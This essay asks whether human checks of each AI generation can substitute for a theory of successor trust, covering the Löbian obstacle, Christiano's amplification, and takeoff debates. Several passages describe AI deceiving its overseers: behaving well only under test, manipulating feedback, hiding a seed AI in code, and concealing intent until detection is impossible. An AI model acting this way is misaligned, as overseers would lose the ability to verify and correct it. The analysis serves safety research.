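# Human checks at every model generation as a substitute for a theory of successor trust

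## What a theory of successor trust was meant to provide

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. A successor is an AI system that an existing system, or a company using that system, builds or trains to replace it. Each step in this sequence is a generation. Whoever builds a successor has to decide whether to rely on it, but can't know what it will do, because a successor worth building will find options its builder missed. A theory of successor trust would be a general account of when an agent has good grounds to rely on a successor, but nobody has a complete one.

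A common response to calls for a theory of successor trust is that nobody needs one. If capability rises gradually, people can examine each generation, alone or with tools they trust, and refuse the ones that fail. How good this checking reply is depends on what the people who wanted a theory were asking for. Much of the demand came between 2013 and 2015 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, co-founded by the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) said that no one knew at all how to create a self-modifying AI "with known, stable preferences". MIRI's staff worried more about this ignorance than about bad people building a self-improving AI.

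### Judging a mind one cannot simulate

The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It played better than any of its programmers. If they had been able to predict its every move, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves. Building it therefore meant giving up that kind of prediction, but they still had excellent reasons to expect it to win. Yudkowsky's encyclopedia entry *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing story about a human of greatly amplified intelligence. Under Vingean uncertainty, one cannot predict what a more capable agent will do but still has grounds for predicting how well it will do.

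The entry compares Deep Blue with an imaginary machine called RandomBlue. Suppose an onlooker assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make next. If there are twenty legal moves and the onlooker has no further insight, each gets five per cent. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The onlooker's forecast of the next move is then the same for both machines, but the onlooker expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move probably means that Deep Blue's search found something good, or that RandomBlue blundered. The onlooker therefore knows something about Deep Blue beyond a forecast of its moves, which is that it chooses them by searching ahead and preferring positions that lead to a win.

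An agent that builds a successor is in the programmers' position. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda, observed that the ordinary tools for reasoning about plans fail here because they evaluate another agent by working out what it would do in each situation. If an agent could do this for every situation its successor might face, the successor would be no smarter than the agent that built it. They contrasted a military drone, which engineers might verify against fixed rules of engagement, with an artificial general, which has to run a whole war and is valuable for strategies that nobody wrote down beforehand.

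The parent must therefore approve a design without knowing what actions it will lead to. Yudkowsky described this task in *Vingean reflection* (2016), an entry named after it. The parent can test the successor in a hundred situations or a million, but it still needs an argument for extending the results to situations it hasn't tested. MIRI's researchers wanted to know what a sound argument of that kind would look like.

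### Agents that act only on proof

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares turned to formal proof because a proof can cover every action a successor might take without listing any of them, much as a proof about all even numbers covers numbers nobody has written down. In the abstract included in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they called it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but defended proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. The usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, did not help them because it makes no allowance for a successor whose actions the agent cannot work out in advance.

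Yudkowsky (2013) announced the central piece of work, a draft paper written with Marcello Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent is one whose decision system will approve building very similar agents with the same goals. Those agents approve further agents in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Approving a near copy turned out to be hard, even though it should be the easiest case of trusting a successor.

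Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system S, a fixed set of axioms and inference rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It acts only after proving in S that the action is safe. Now it considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system.

1. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent must first prove that it is safe. Since the agent cannot list the successor's future actions, it needs a general result: whatever the successor does will be safe.
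2. The agent knows the successor's design. It can therefore prove that if the successor performs some action b, then S contains a proof that b is safe.
3. It remains to pass from "S proves that b is safe" to "b is safe".

The last step looks trivial, given that the agent relies on S for everything it does. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is the reason the agent cannot take it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, give it in a sentence: whenever a system can prove the conditional "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P itself, whatever statement P may be. With □X for "X is provable", it reads

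□(□P → P) → □P.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose S proves □P → P, and we add to S the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system proves that S has no proof of P. It therefore proves its own consistency, because a contradiction derived from "not P" would be a proof of P in S. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent. So "not P" leads to a contradiction in S, and S proves P.

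When P is "b is safe," the agent can prove that a proof of b's safety would make b safe only if it can already prove b safe. It therefore has no general assurance, only a list of actions it has proved safe individually, and it lacks such a list for a more capable successor. The designers can't simply add the missing step as an axiom, because a system containing the principle "whatever this very system proves is true" would, by the same theorem, prove that 0 = 1, and therefore that every action is safe. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle. As Soares and Fallenstein explained, it prevents an agent from inferring that its successor's reasoning is sound because the successor reasons much as the agent does and the agent's own reasoning is sound.

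After a MIRI workshop in December 2013, the mathematician Nik Weaver restated the difficulty with an example that involves no superior intelligence. In Weaver (2013), *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, a machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same system. The assistant reports that it has proved the sentence that would license the machine to act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly, but still cannot act on the report. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. This is merely tedious for one theorem, but a successor's future decisions come with no finished proof to check.

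There is a way around this, but it works for only a limited number of generations. Let S₁ be the system S plus the principle that whatever S proves is true. Adding this principle is harmless if S is sound, because it concerns S and not S₁ itself. An agent reasoning in S₁ can then approve a successor that reasons in S. Likewise, S₂ adds the same principle about S₁, and so on upwards. An agent that starts at S₁₀ can approve a successor at S₉, which can approve one at S₈, until the tenth successor reasons in S and can approve no more. Self-improvement was meant to make successors more capable, but here each successor has fewer axioms than its parent and can prove less, so it may have fewer actions open to it, even though it may run on faster hardware.

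### Partial solutions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but said they had only partly dealt with the underlying puzzle. One method adds an unknown number κ to the proof system and lets an agent accept its successor's theorems with κ lowered by one. Parent and successor can then use the same system, but the guarantee covers only κ steps, and κ has no specified value.

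A simpler remedy keeps the logic and changes the rule for acting, so that the machine may act when it has proved either that an action is safe or that such a proof exists. Weaver pointed out that this works for the machine with the assistant but fails elsewhere. The machine may be able to prove that, for each number n, it can prove some statement about n, and still be unable to conclude that the statement holds for every n. Permission to act across an open-ended range of situations would naturally have that form. Weaver's own proposal adds a notion of "assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. Its logic no longer assumes that every sentence is either true or false, and it has no general principle leading from "assertible" to "true". The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, and it proves no false statement of arithmetic as long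 as the underlying arithmetic is sound. The agent's designer must then accept "assertible" as good enough to act on.

These repairs all apply to logical proof, but an agent in the world reasons mostly with probabilities. Yudkowsky regarded this as the deeper problem. Logical proof is monotonic, meaning that a theorem stays proved when the agent learns something new. A probability can fall with new evidence, so a successor may learn something that undermines its parent's confident verdict. The draft paper offered what its abstract called a very crude extension to probabilistic settings and left the general problem open. According to Soares and Fallenstein, many of the same difficulties carry over to early attempts at probabilistic logic, so the Löbian obstacle may not be just an artefact of proof-based agents.

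Work on the obstacle has continued on a small scale. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, of the kind game theorists and philosophers use to model agents, become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. It offers two replacement logics that remain consistent. In programming languages research, Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that programs able to rewrite themselves be required to attach a proof to each change. Recent progress in verification and language models has made this idea more practical.

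No existing AI system decides what to do by searching for proofs, so it is unclear how much this research should count. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement argued that one could as well model a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that tunes its own weights, and that work on any one such model was very unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky replied that the field had to start somewhere, and that a paper on how one economy could build another while preserving a fixed set of basic prices would interest him a good deal. He granted that the announced paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He drew an analogy to chess, saying that someone who cannot say how to play perfectly even with infinite computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of building a player with limited power. This is a fair defence of the research as a first step, but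 it doesn't show that an AI trained by other methods would face the same obstacle.

### Why errors at each self-modification mattered

Yudkowsky's reason for thinking a machine should need proof, when people manage with good evidence, concerned what happens over a long series of changes. In October 2013 he and MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, discussed strategy with three sceptical visitors: Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky doubted that an agent could prove its reasoning free of loss at every change. He hoped it might prove the weaker claim that it could expect its reasoning to improve, without a "conditionally independent probability of error" each time it modified itself.

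A copyist who slips once in every ten thousand words runs a fresh risk on each page, and over a long enough book will almost certainly make a mistake. A misprint in the original may spoil every copy, but its probability does not grow with the number of copies. Yudkowsky wanted self-modification to carry only this second kind of risk, as proof does. His June post had made the same argument for the tiling work, saying that proofs are as strong as their axioms and that, if the axioms are true, further steps add no significant risk. He expressly denied seeking a feeling of absolute safety. He also limited the claim to some kinds of change at some stages of development, reasoning that the changes take place on a computer chip, which is an unusually predictable environment.

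This is also why he distrusted testing. He told the visitors that if a barrel contains independent draws from one distribution, a thousand good draws are fine evidence about the next. Once a system becomes far more capable, its behavior is no longer a draw from the same barrel. He imagined an AI that can produce smiles only by making people happy. Its programmers see ten thousand successes and misread its goal. When it later gains the means to manufacture smiling faces directly, it does that instead, still pursuing the goal it had from the start.

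Steinhardt found the example unconvincing. He said that the world changes constantly, and that a system that judged things so superficially would fail long before it became powerful. Amodei similarly said that many potentially dangerous systems would first make mistakes that crippled them, so being safe and working at all might go together. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe system has to work, but not that a working system has to be safe. When a belief is wrong, he argued, "reality bites back" and the healthy parts of the system can detect the error. But if a tenth of an agent's goals are altered, the other nine tenths get no such evidence from the world.

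That asymmetry is the best part of the argument, and it explains why Yudkowsky would not leave errors of this sort to correct themselves. It does not rule out people correcting them. The risk at each step accumulates only if a warped goal persists, and people who found and repaired it between steps would stop the accumulation. Yudkowsky said something close to this himself. He told the visitors he would be much more optimistic about civilisation's handling of AI disasters if he expected them to grow gradually, in sizes people could plot on neat charts, but he expected a sudden jump. The demand for a theory therefore rested partly on mathematics, which has held up, and partly on that forecast.

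### Trust in oneself, in a successor, and by people

"Trust" in this literature covers several relations, and an answer about one of them need not help with the others.

The question of whether an agent can trust itself arises even when it builds no successor. Weaver described a machine that has a short proof that a longer proof of some sentence exists, but the longer proof would take an astronomical time to write out. The machine knows that it could prove the sentence but cannot act on that knowledge. Yudkowsky saw the same problem in ordinary thought. A chess player that decides to think for another minute is relying on ideas it cannot foresee, and it would not bother if it expected those ideas to aim at losing. In the essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, on the website Arbital, the researcher Paul Christiano asked why an agent that cannot formally believe that whatever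 it believes is true should even regard its own continued existence as valuable.

Trusting a successor requires more than trusting one's own reasoning. The successor may know things its parent does not and use methods its parent never had. Even a parent with complete confidence in its own reasoning could make a mistake in handing over its goals and build a successor that pursues the wrong ones. Demski and Garrabrant describe the relation as an unusual case of one party acting on behalf of another. The parent has all the power in the sense that it decides exactly what to build, but the successor is so much more intelligent that, in another sense, it has all the power.

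A perfect solution to the agent's problem of trusting its successor would not settle whether people can trust either of them. An AI that wants only to make paperclips, given a flawless theory of successor trust, would produce a long line of ever more capable systems that want only to make paperclips, each of them right to rely on the next. Soares and Fallenstein kept the two questions apart for this reason, noting that a reliable design is beneficial only if the resulting agent pursues desirable outcomes. People who judge a new model also reason differently from a machine confined to one proof system, though it is disputed whether that frees them from the machine's difficulty. Under the checking reply, people would examine each new model to decide whether to trust it, and would leave the agents' own questions unanswered.

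## The checking reply, premise by premise

The checking reply sounds simple, but as an argument it rests on six premises.

1. Gradual steps: each generation is only a little more capable than the last, and people have time to check it before the next one arrives.
2. Human presence: people still take part in each generation closely enough to check it.
3. Competent verifier: whoever or whatever judges the new model can tell whether it is safe. The verifier may be a person, a fixed program or an earlier model.
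4. Carry-over from test to use: what the check shows about the model stays true once the model is in use.
5. No build-up of errors: the mistakes that checks miss do not add up over the generations.
6. Binding result: when a model fails its check, the company does not use it.

The reply then infers that no agent needs a theory of successor trust.

People can hope to verify each new model competently mainly because it should be only slightly better than one they already know, and so hold few surprises. But a small gain in general ability can bring an important new skill, such as recognising a test. The model may then behave well in tests but not in use, and the verifier may misjudge it. People may also sign off on work they can't really assess if AI systems do most of the research behind a safety check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that such research will contain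 undetected systematic errors, partly because training concentrates an AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

Making a check's result binding is harder than it sounds. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people might struggle to take work back from AI systems that were not doing what they wanted. There may be no comparably efficient way to do the work, which makes opting out a hard coordination problem. People may also be unsure how things are going. The first reason applies less to a company that refuses a new model, because it can at least keep the old one, unless its competitors move to newer models.

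Even if all six premises hold, they don't establish the conclusion on their own, because they are about people checking models and the conclusion is about every agent. An AI system might also have to decide whether to help build its successor. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that an AI able to improve itself has, in principle, much the same reasons as people to fear more capable systems, even those produced by its own self-improvement. Salib expects such AIs to avoid self-improvement, though some might be too limited to see the danger and others might solve the problem and proceed safely. An AI in this position would want its own grounds for trusting a successor, whatever people had decided. The inference works only if people make the decision regardless of the AI's doubts, or if the AI is willing to rely on their verdict.

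### A chain of checks as an induction

Mathematicians often use induction to prove that a statement holds for every whole number. They show that it holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. It therefore holds for 1, then for 2, and so on. The checking reply has the same structure. Let P(n) mean that model n is safe, and number the first model 0. That model is weak enough for people to examine thoroughly, which gives P(0). The check then has to establish that P(n) implies P(n + 1).

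If people could judge every model from scratch, their verdict on a new model would not depend on the old one, and they would have a series of separate checks instead of an induction. Their verdicts become dependent when they use model n as a trusted tool for judging model n + 1, and an unsafe model n could then lead them to approve an unsafe successor.

Induction requires the step to hold without exception. The statement "n is less than a million" is true of 0, and the step from n to n + 1 works for every n except 999,999. Although the step fails only once, the statement is false for every number from a million upwards. A chain of models could have an exception like this at the first generation able to deceive its verifier, and a long record of good steps would not show where it was.

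Chance adds a second difficulty. Suppose that, when all the models so far have been safe, the next one has a probability ε of being unsafe and passing its check anyway. If ε is the same at every step, the probability that n successors in a row are all safe is

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one per cent, this probability is about 90 per cent for ten successors and 37 per cent for a hundred, and it falls towards zero as the line grows. Yudkowsky was trying to avoid this decline when he asked for self-modification without a fresh chance of error each time. Proof would remove ε altogether, but the total risk also stays small if ε starts small and shrinks quickly enough. If the risk is one per cent at the first step and halves at each later one, the total stays below two per cent however long the line becomes. The premise of no build-up can therefore hold without perfect checks, but only if the line of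 successors is short or the checks improve quickly even as the models become harder to judge.

### Testing along the way in 2013

An early version of the reply appears in the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published. Karnofsky objected that the discussion assumed someone would have to give an AI its goals and then press "go". He expected many opportunities for testing and discovery before that. He agreed that people would have to solve the philosophical problems, but thought they would do it better in a laboratory where they could experiment on a real AI. Steinhardt also doubted that safety had to be built in from the start. He thought that the more safety research was done, the later in development designers could add safety.

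Amodei made the most concrete suggestion. An AI would explain its output, and people would tell it whether the steps made sense. To keep the AI from learning to manipulate them, the designers might limit the rounds of feedback before changing the design significantly, and he wanted the AI to store as little as possible between rounds. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs the wing of a Boeing 747, loses its memory and then designs the rest of the plane must still produce parts that fit together. He argued that whatever led the AI to manipulate people the first time would lead it to do so again.

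They then discussed a plan with one bad part hidden in it. Amodei thought that if an AI's advice went wrong gradually, people could stop following it, so the real danger was a run of good results followed by a catastrophe. Yudkowsky imagined people asking for code to help a protein facility cure malaria. The code does the job, but it also contains the seed of a small AI, which the documentation calls a "malaria curing efficiency modulator". People can't follow the explanation, so they give up on it and run the code. Amodei answered that people could ask the AI to predict the future with and without that component, and spot the difference. Yudkowsky accepted that this could work, unless someone had already stopped the AI from looking more than a year ahead because the limit seemed safer.

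Amodei called transparency, or how well people can see what such a system is doing, the linchpin of the debate. Yudkowsky said that if the whole problem proved much easier than he expected, easier transparency would be the reason. That is a concession on the premise that the verifier is competent. He also made a concession on the premise of gradual steps when he said that gradually growing disasters would make him more optimistic.

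Yudkowsky said that even with a mature theory, people would check the work at many points during development. They would use the theory to estimate how likely a mistake was at each point and how likely they were to notice it. They would let the system act once they calculated that more supervision would make the outcome worse. People without such a theory can carry out the same checks, but they have less idea how much safety each one adds.

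### Christiano's chain of overseers

Christiano defended the reply more fully in an Arbital essay, where he considered an AI that shares its makers' values and estimates things as well as they do. When this AI thinks about building a successor, it estimates how good the successor would be as it would estimate anything else, and it has no special tendency to get that estimate wrong. It therefore needs good judgement but no separate theory of successors. Christiano thought people trust themselves in much the same way, because they have seen how reliable they are rather than because they accept an axiom about it.

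The essay then addresses the worry about a long series of changes. It argues that earlier versions can watch their successors at work. A dangerous bug would have to leave a program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing its aim, and it would have to get past several supervisory systems at once. Christiano also thought people should talk about "tens" of changes at most, not billions, because ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply efficiency more than thirteenfold, by which time the AI has made the earlier design work obsolete. If a change brings only a small benefit, the old system can easily oversee the new one by listening to its arguments and judging what it produces.

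A short chain helps but does not by itself make the risk small. With thirty successors and a one per cent risk at each, the probability of at least one unsafe model is about 26 per cent. Reducing that to one per cent requires a risk of about one in three thousand at each step. Christiano added that related changes tend to fail together, so if the first few go well, later ones are probably less risky. But the same tendency weakens his appeal to several supervisory systems. As *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out, AI systems that share weights, data and training may also share their mistakes.

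With his amplification proposal, Christiano tried to build the inductive step itself. The proposal starts from the idea that a weaker agent with much more time or help can oversee a slightly smarter one. In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a human overseer first trains an assistant, A[0]. In the amplification step, the human delegates work to A[0], as a chief executive delegates to a team, and can then do things that were impossible before. In the distillation step, the human and the assistants train a new model, A[1], to do such work by itself, and the cycle repeats.

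*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable summary, describes each cycle as two steps forward and one step back. The new model is stronger than the old one but much weaker than a human working with a team of old ones, so the human and the team together should still be able to judge it. Thorough examination takes a lot of resources, so they do it only at random and penalise any sign of subversion severely. These examinations happen during training, whereas at a human checkpoint people examine a finished model, but both depend on a verifier that can recognise bad reasoning.

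Small losses could still add up. If an overseer delegates to an assistant, who delegates to another, the hundredth assistant may have a badly distorted idea of what the overseer wanted. Christiano's answer, as Zhu reports it, was to change P(n) so that it relied on each model passing on corrigibility, rather than passing on its alignment intact. Corrigibility here means roughly being helpful while staying extremely cautious about whether one is helping, and asking when in doubt. His intuitions were that corrigibility is simple enough for people to teach, and that a sufficiently corrigible model will try to become more corrigible, so the property grows stronger from one generation to the next. If the second intuition is right, the risk of failure would shrink with each generation, as a long chain requires. Christiano said he would be far more pessimistic about the entire plan if corrigibility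 turned out not to be learnable or robust.

A critical essay named after *ALBA*, one version of the proposal, questions whether the same P(n) applies at every step of the chain. A reward may match human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few strange ones that people can imagine. But a more capable agent can create circumstances nobody imagined, where it is unclear what a match would be. The meaning of "aligned" would then change as capability grew, whereas an induction has to be about the same statement throughout. Corrigibility may avoid some of this problem, since "ask people when in doubt" also applies in unfamiliar situations, as long as people can understand the question.

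Christiano did not think his work was finished. Zhu lists several open problems, including how to guarantee a model's behaviour in the worst case and how to define corrigibility formally. Zhu adds that solving them might take substantial progress on research like MIRI's. An attempt to do without a theory of successor trust could therefore need a good deal of theory itself.

### Whether people can manage without the theory

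Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, drew heavily on Christiano in 2017 when he explained his doubts about MIRI's research. Dewey favoured training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people had endorsed. He saw little room for MIRI's approach to help if this worked, and he gave it about a ten per cent chance of helping significantly, even once mature. He still wanted funders to support some of it.

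Dewey also thought that if the lack of a theory left people exposed to serious problems, some of those problems would probably cause failures in earlier, weaker systems, and researchers looking for them would notice. He made an exception for failures that appear only in very capable systems, such as an AI that behaves well only while it is weak.

Soares, answering Dewey, agreed with part of this. He did not think an AI had to be free of bugs or proven safe to be worth running. A serious flaw, he wrote, would most likely stop the system from working or make it misaligned in a way its developers could easily see. He worried that a team might then know its system was misaligned and be unable to fix it in any reasonable time. He compared this to a choice made in the 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. On this view, people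 need theory mainly to repair a model or to avoid the bad design choice. Checking lets people detect a flawed model and refuse it, but not repair it, so the checking reply works only for as long as they can do without the model they refused.

The researcher Jessica Taylor traced the disagreement to different ideas of what makes a system trustworthy. MIRI's researchers wanted to understand reasoning well enough to explain why a design pursues the goals it does, and they distrusted any design without such an explanation. Christiano wanted to take whatever technique produced capable systems and turn it into an equally capable safe one, or find out exactly what prevented this. Taylor (2017), in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, shared many of his intuitions but objected that his plan rested on a series of merely plausible claims. Nobody had a mathematical model of human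 reasoners that could be used to show that amplification would work. Christiano replied that he did not expect a formal proof and was aiming for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, with very good evidence for each.

In an exchange below Taylor's essay, Christiano and the commenter Wei Dai discussed how good that evidence has to be. Christiano said he was happy to trust his own future reasoning, even though his future self would use toasters and textbooks without a full account of how they might affect his thinking. Dai answered that people have plenty of evidence about toasters and textbooks. A physics textbook might contain subtle mistakes, but nobody today can exploit the reasoning errors they cause, whereas somebody might be able to in a world with superintelligent AIs. Christiano is right that people often trust things sensibly without a theory, but his examples come from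 a setting that more capable successors would change.

### Three forms of the reply

The reply that checks make a theory unnecessary can take three forms. In the strong form, no agent ever needs a theory, however capable AI becomes. In the limited form, nobody needs one up to some level of capability. In the temporary form, people will eventually need one, and checks keep them safe while they look for it. Each form requires all six premises to hold, but for different lengths of time, and the content of two premises also changes from one form to another.

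| Form | How long the premises must hold | No build-up of errors | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | At every generation, without end | The risk at each step keeps shrinking fast enough | People refuse any model that fails |
| Limited | Up to the chosen level | The total risk stays small over a limited number of steps | People also refuse models above the level |
| Temporary | Until people have a theory they can rely on | The total risk stays small over an unknown number of steps | People also refuse models that they cannot check without the theory |

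Christiano's aim of building assistants of any level of capability comes closest to the strong form. This form conflicts directly with much of the case for MIRI's research. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted that case into four arguments. Three are versions of the claim that aligning AI is hopeless without a better understanding of agents, and they differ in how precise that understanding has to be. The fourth is only that the research is useful, which is compatible with all three forms of the checking reply because a theory could help even if people can manage without one.

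The limited form avoids the endless chain, but people then have to know where the limit is. They also have to reject models that have passed every available check, because those models are too capable for the checks to mean much. Rejecting such a model is harder to defend inside a company than dropping one that has visibly misbehaved.

Karnofsky's laboratory fits the temporary form, and so does a scenario that Zhu describes. Two countries in an arms race build AI systems that stay under human control. The systems help broker a treaty, and in the peace that follows, researchers solve the foundational problems and build a self-improving AI that is provably safe. In the Open Philanthropy conversation, even Yudkowsky allowed for a stage at which people stay in the loop because they are unsure of getting a design right the first time. He thought they should use whatever abilities they had at that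 stage to get out of it. But he imagined that they would already have the basic theory, which people in the temporary form still lack.

The temporary form also needs somebody to find the theory in time, and AI systems would probably do much of the work. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests beginning with experimental research, where people can check results more easily, and using it to test and improve ways of evaluating conceptual work, which people otherwise have to judge mostly by thinking about it. A theory of successor trust is conceptual work. Models might produce one that rests on arguments people cannot evaluate, which *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists among the dangers of automating safety research. The verifier would then have to be competent to judge the theory as well as the models.

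## How takeoff speed sets the number and length of human checkpoints

Examining a new model takes time, and AI research continues in the meantime. The number of possible human checkpoints therefore depends on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Progress can be gradual in one sense and still leave people almost no time for checks, so assuming gradual steps does not guarantee enough time.

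### Continuous, slow and in small steps

Progress is continuous if AI passes through every level of ability without sudden jumps. It is slow if this takes many years. It comes in small steps if each model a company deploys is only a little better than the last. Checking every generation requires progress to be slow and to come in small steps, and continuity doesn't guarantee either.

The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses Mount Everest to show that continuous change can still be steep. Points a millimetre apart on its face differ very little in height, but nobody should try to ski down it. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. In a more extreme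 case, if capability doubled every day, it would still pass through every level, but a team that spent two weeks examining a model would deliver its report when the newest system was 16,000 times as capable.

The size of the steps between models depends partly on companies' decisions about release and spending. In a debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano expected the usefulness of AI to rise smoothly, with step sizes that depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release something. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the debate a week later, Yudkowsky brought up the qualitative change many people had felt between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano pointed out that a hundredfold increase in spending is a lot of money. Even if ability rises quite smoothly with spending, a large increase in spending could still leave a wide gap between one model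 and the next.

Writers also measure takeoff from different starting points. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definitions the research group AI Impacts quotes, measured from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy starts earlier, at AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, and stops at 100 per cent. In the version on Coefficient Giving's website, Davidson says that the time from sub-human but hugely influential AI to human-level AI seems the bigger crux. That period also matters more for checking, because people can still hope to understand most of what they are examining.

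### Doublings and thresholds

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise any growing economy that doubled in a year would qualify, since the four years ending with that year would also contain a doubling.

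World output grows by three or four per cent a year, so it doubles in about twenty years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff is very fast by historical standards. In a later essay, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he wrote that AI would probably take years rather than decades to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition, with a real chance that it would take only months.

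Christiano expected early warning because a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the full version. If many people are trying, somebody will build the worse version first, and an AI slightly worse than a superintelligence would already transform the economy. But his definition of a slow takeoff is an awkward guide to checkpoints. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI might improve slowly and have no major effect on the economy until shortly before it becomes transformative. People would then have had years to examine it, but the takeoff wouldn't count as slow. A takeoff could also count as slow but leave little time to examine each model, if the economy spent four years adopting existing AI while companies began to replace their internal models every few weeks.

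Yudkowsky rejected the whole picture. He told Christiano that he mainly expected growth to stay at five per cent a year until everybody suddenly died, with no stage of enormous growth in between. He did not deny that the fatal system would have precursors, but a precursor may come only shortly before the system itself. Physicists at the University of Chicago had a nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction only an hour before they had the first one that could.

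Yudkowsky's best example was the neutron multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons that each neutron in a chain reaction produces in the next round. If a reaction starts with a thousand neutrons and runs for ten thousand rounds, a factor of 0.999 almost certainly leaves none, while a factor of 1.001 leaves about 22 million. A smooth change of a fifth of one per cent in the factor separates these outcomes. Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement might work like this. Below some threshold, each improvement would lead to less than one further improvement and the process would die out, while just above it the process would run away.

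Christiano did not believe in such a threshold. He argued that earlier systems could do nearly as well at anything the last system could do. If one AI could "foom" (improve itself explosively) in a day, then an AI years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have taken off first. The two men agreed that an AI needing two years to foom would come before one needing two hours. They disagreed about whether it would come more than two years before. Christiano guessed that the time needed halves every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, so his guess would put the two systems about thirteen years apart.

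Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who joined the second discussion, framed the disagreement in terms of how long an AI system would have to run before it foomed. For early systems that time is infinite, because they would never foom. Yudkowsky expected it to drop from infinity straight to a fairly small number as systems improved, and Christiano expected it to drop to a fairly large number and then keep falling. If Christiano is right, people will see slow versions of the dangerous process while they can still interrupt it.

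History does not settle whether AI progress will come in a sudden jump. AI Impacts judges in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that large jumps in technology are rare. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary of the wider debate, reports that AI Impacts found ten large and robust jumps in 38 historical trends, but the group had looked for trends likely to contain them. One commenter who tried to correct for this put the rate at 24 per cent, and the researcher Rohin Shah thought the rate for AI in particular might be as low as five per cent. Some of the jumps happened when an improving technology reached a threshold. For example, aircraft had been improving for years, but the record time for crossing the Atlantic fell abruptly once an aeroplane could make the trip without stopping, because it was much faster than any ship.

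Christiano conceded one large jump within AI, estimating that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in computer Go. He attributed this to how little anyone had invested in Go before, and he expected fewer such surprises in a field where companies were already spending heavily. Yudkowsky answered that inventors often make the decisive discovery just outside the areas where the money is going.

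Yudkowsky and Christiano also struggled to find a bet, because Yudkowsky's theory was consistent with almost anything happening before the end. He did say ten per cent economic growth clearly due to AI would look much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. But a long run of smooth progress is weaker evidence against a threshold than it seems, since a nuclear pile also behaves smoothly until it goes critical.

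### What earlier systems could teach

The two men drew opposite lessons about learning from weaker models. Yudkowsky described an AI that could hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would not start anything suspicious, because it would expect to be caught. A slightly later and more capable AI that was sure of hiding everything would have no such reason to hold back, but the operators would have seen only good behaviour from the earlier system. Yudkowsky expected most operators to be pleased that their AI had learned to avoid things they disliked. The few who recognised a warning would not know how to fix the problem, and if they stopped, somebody else would continue.

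In the 2022 essay, Christiano separated two claims that he thought Yudkowsky often treated as one. He accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. They can build small models of the failures they fear and study deception in systems too weak to do much harm. They can also keep training an AI as its intelligence gradually rises, so its training never has to carry over from low to high intelligence in one leap.

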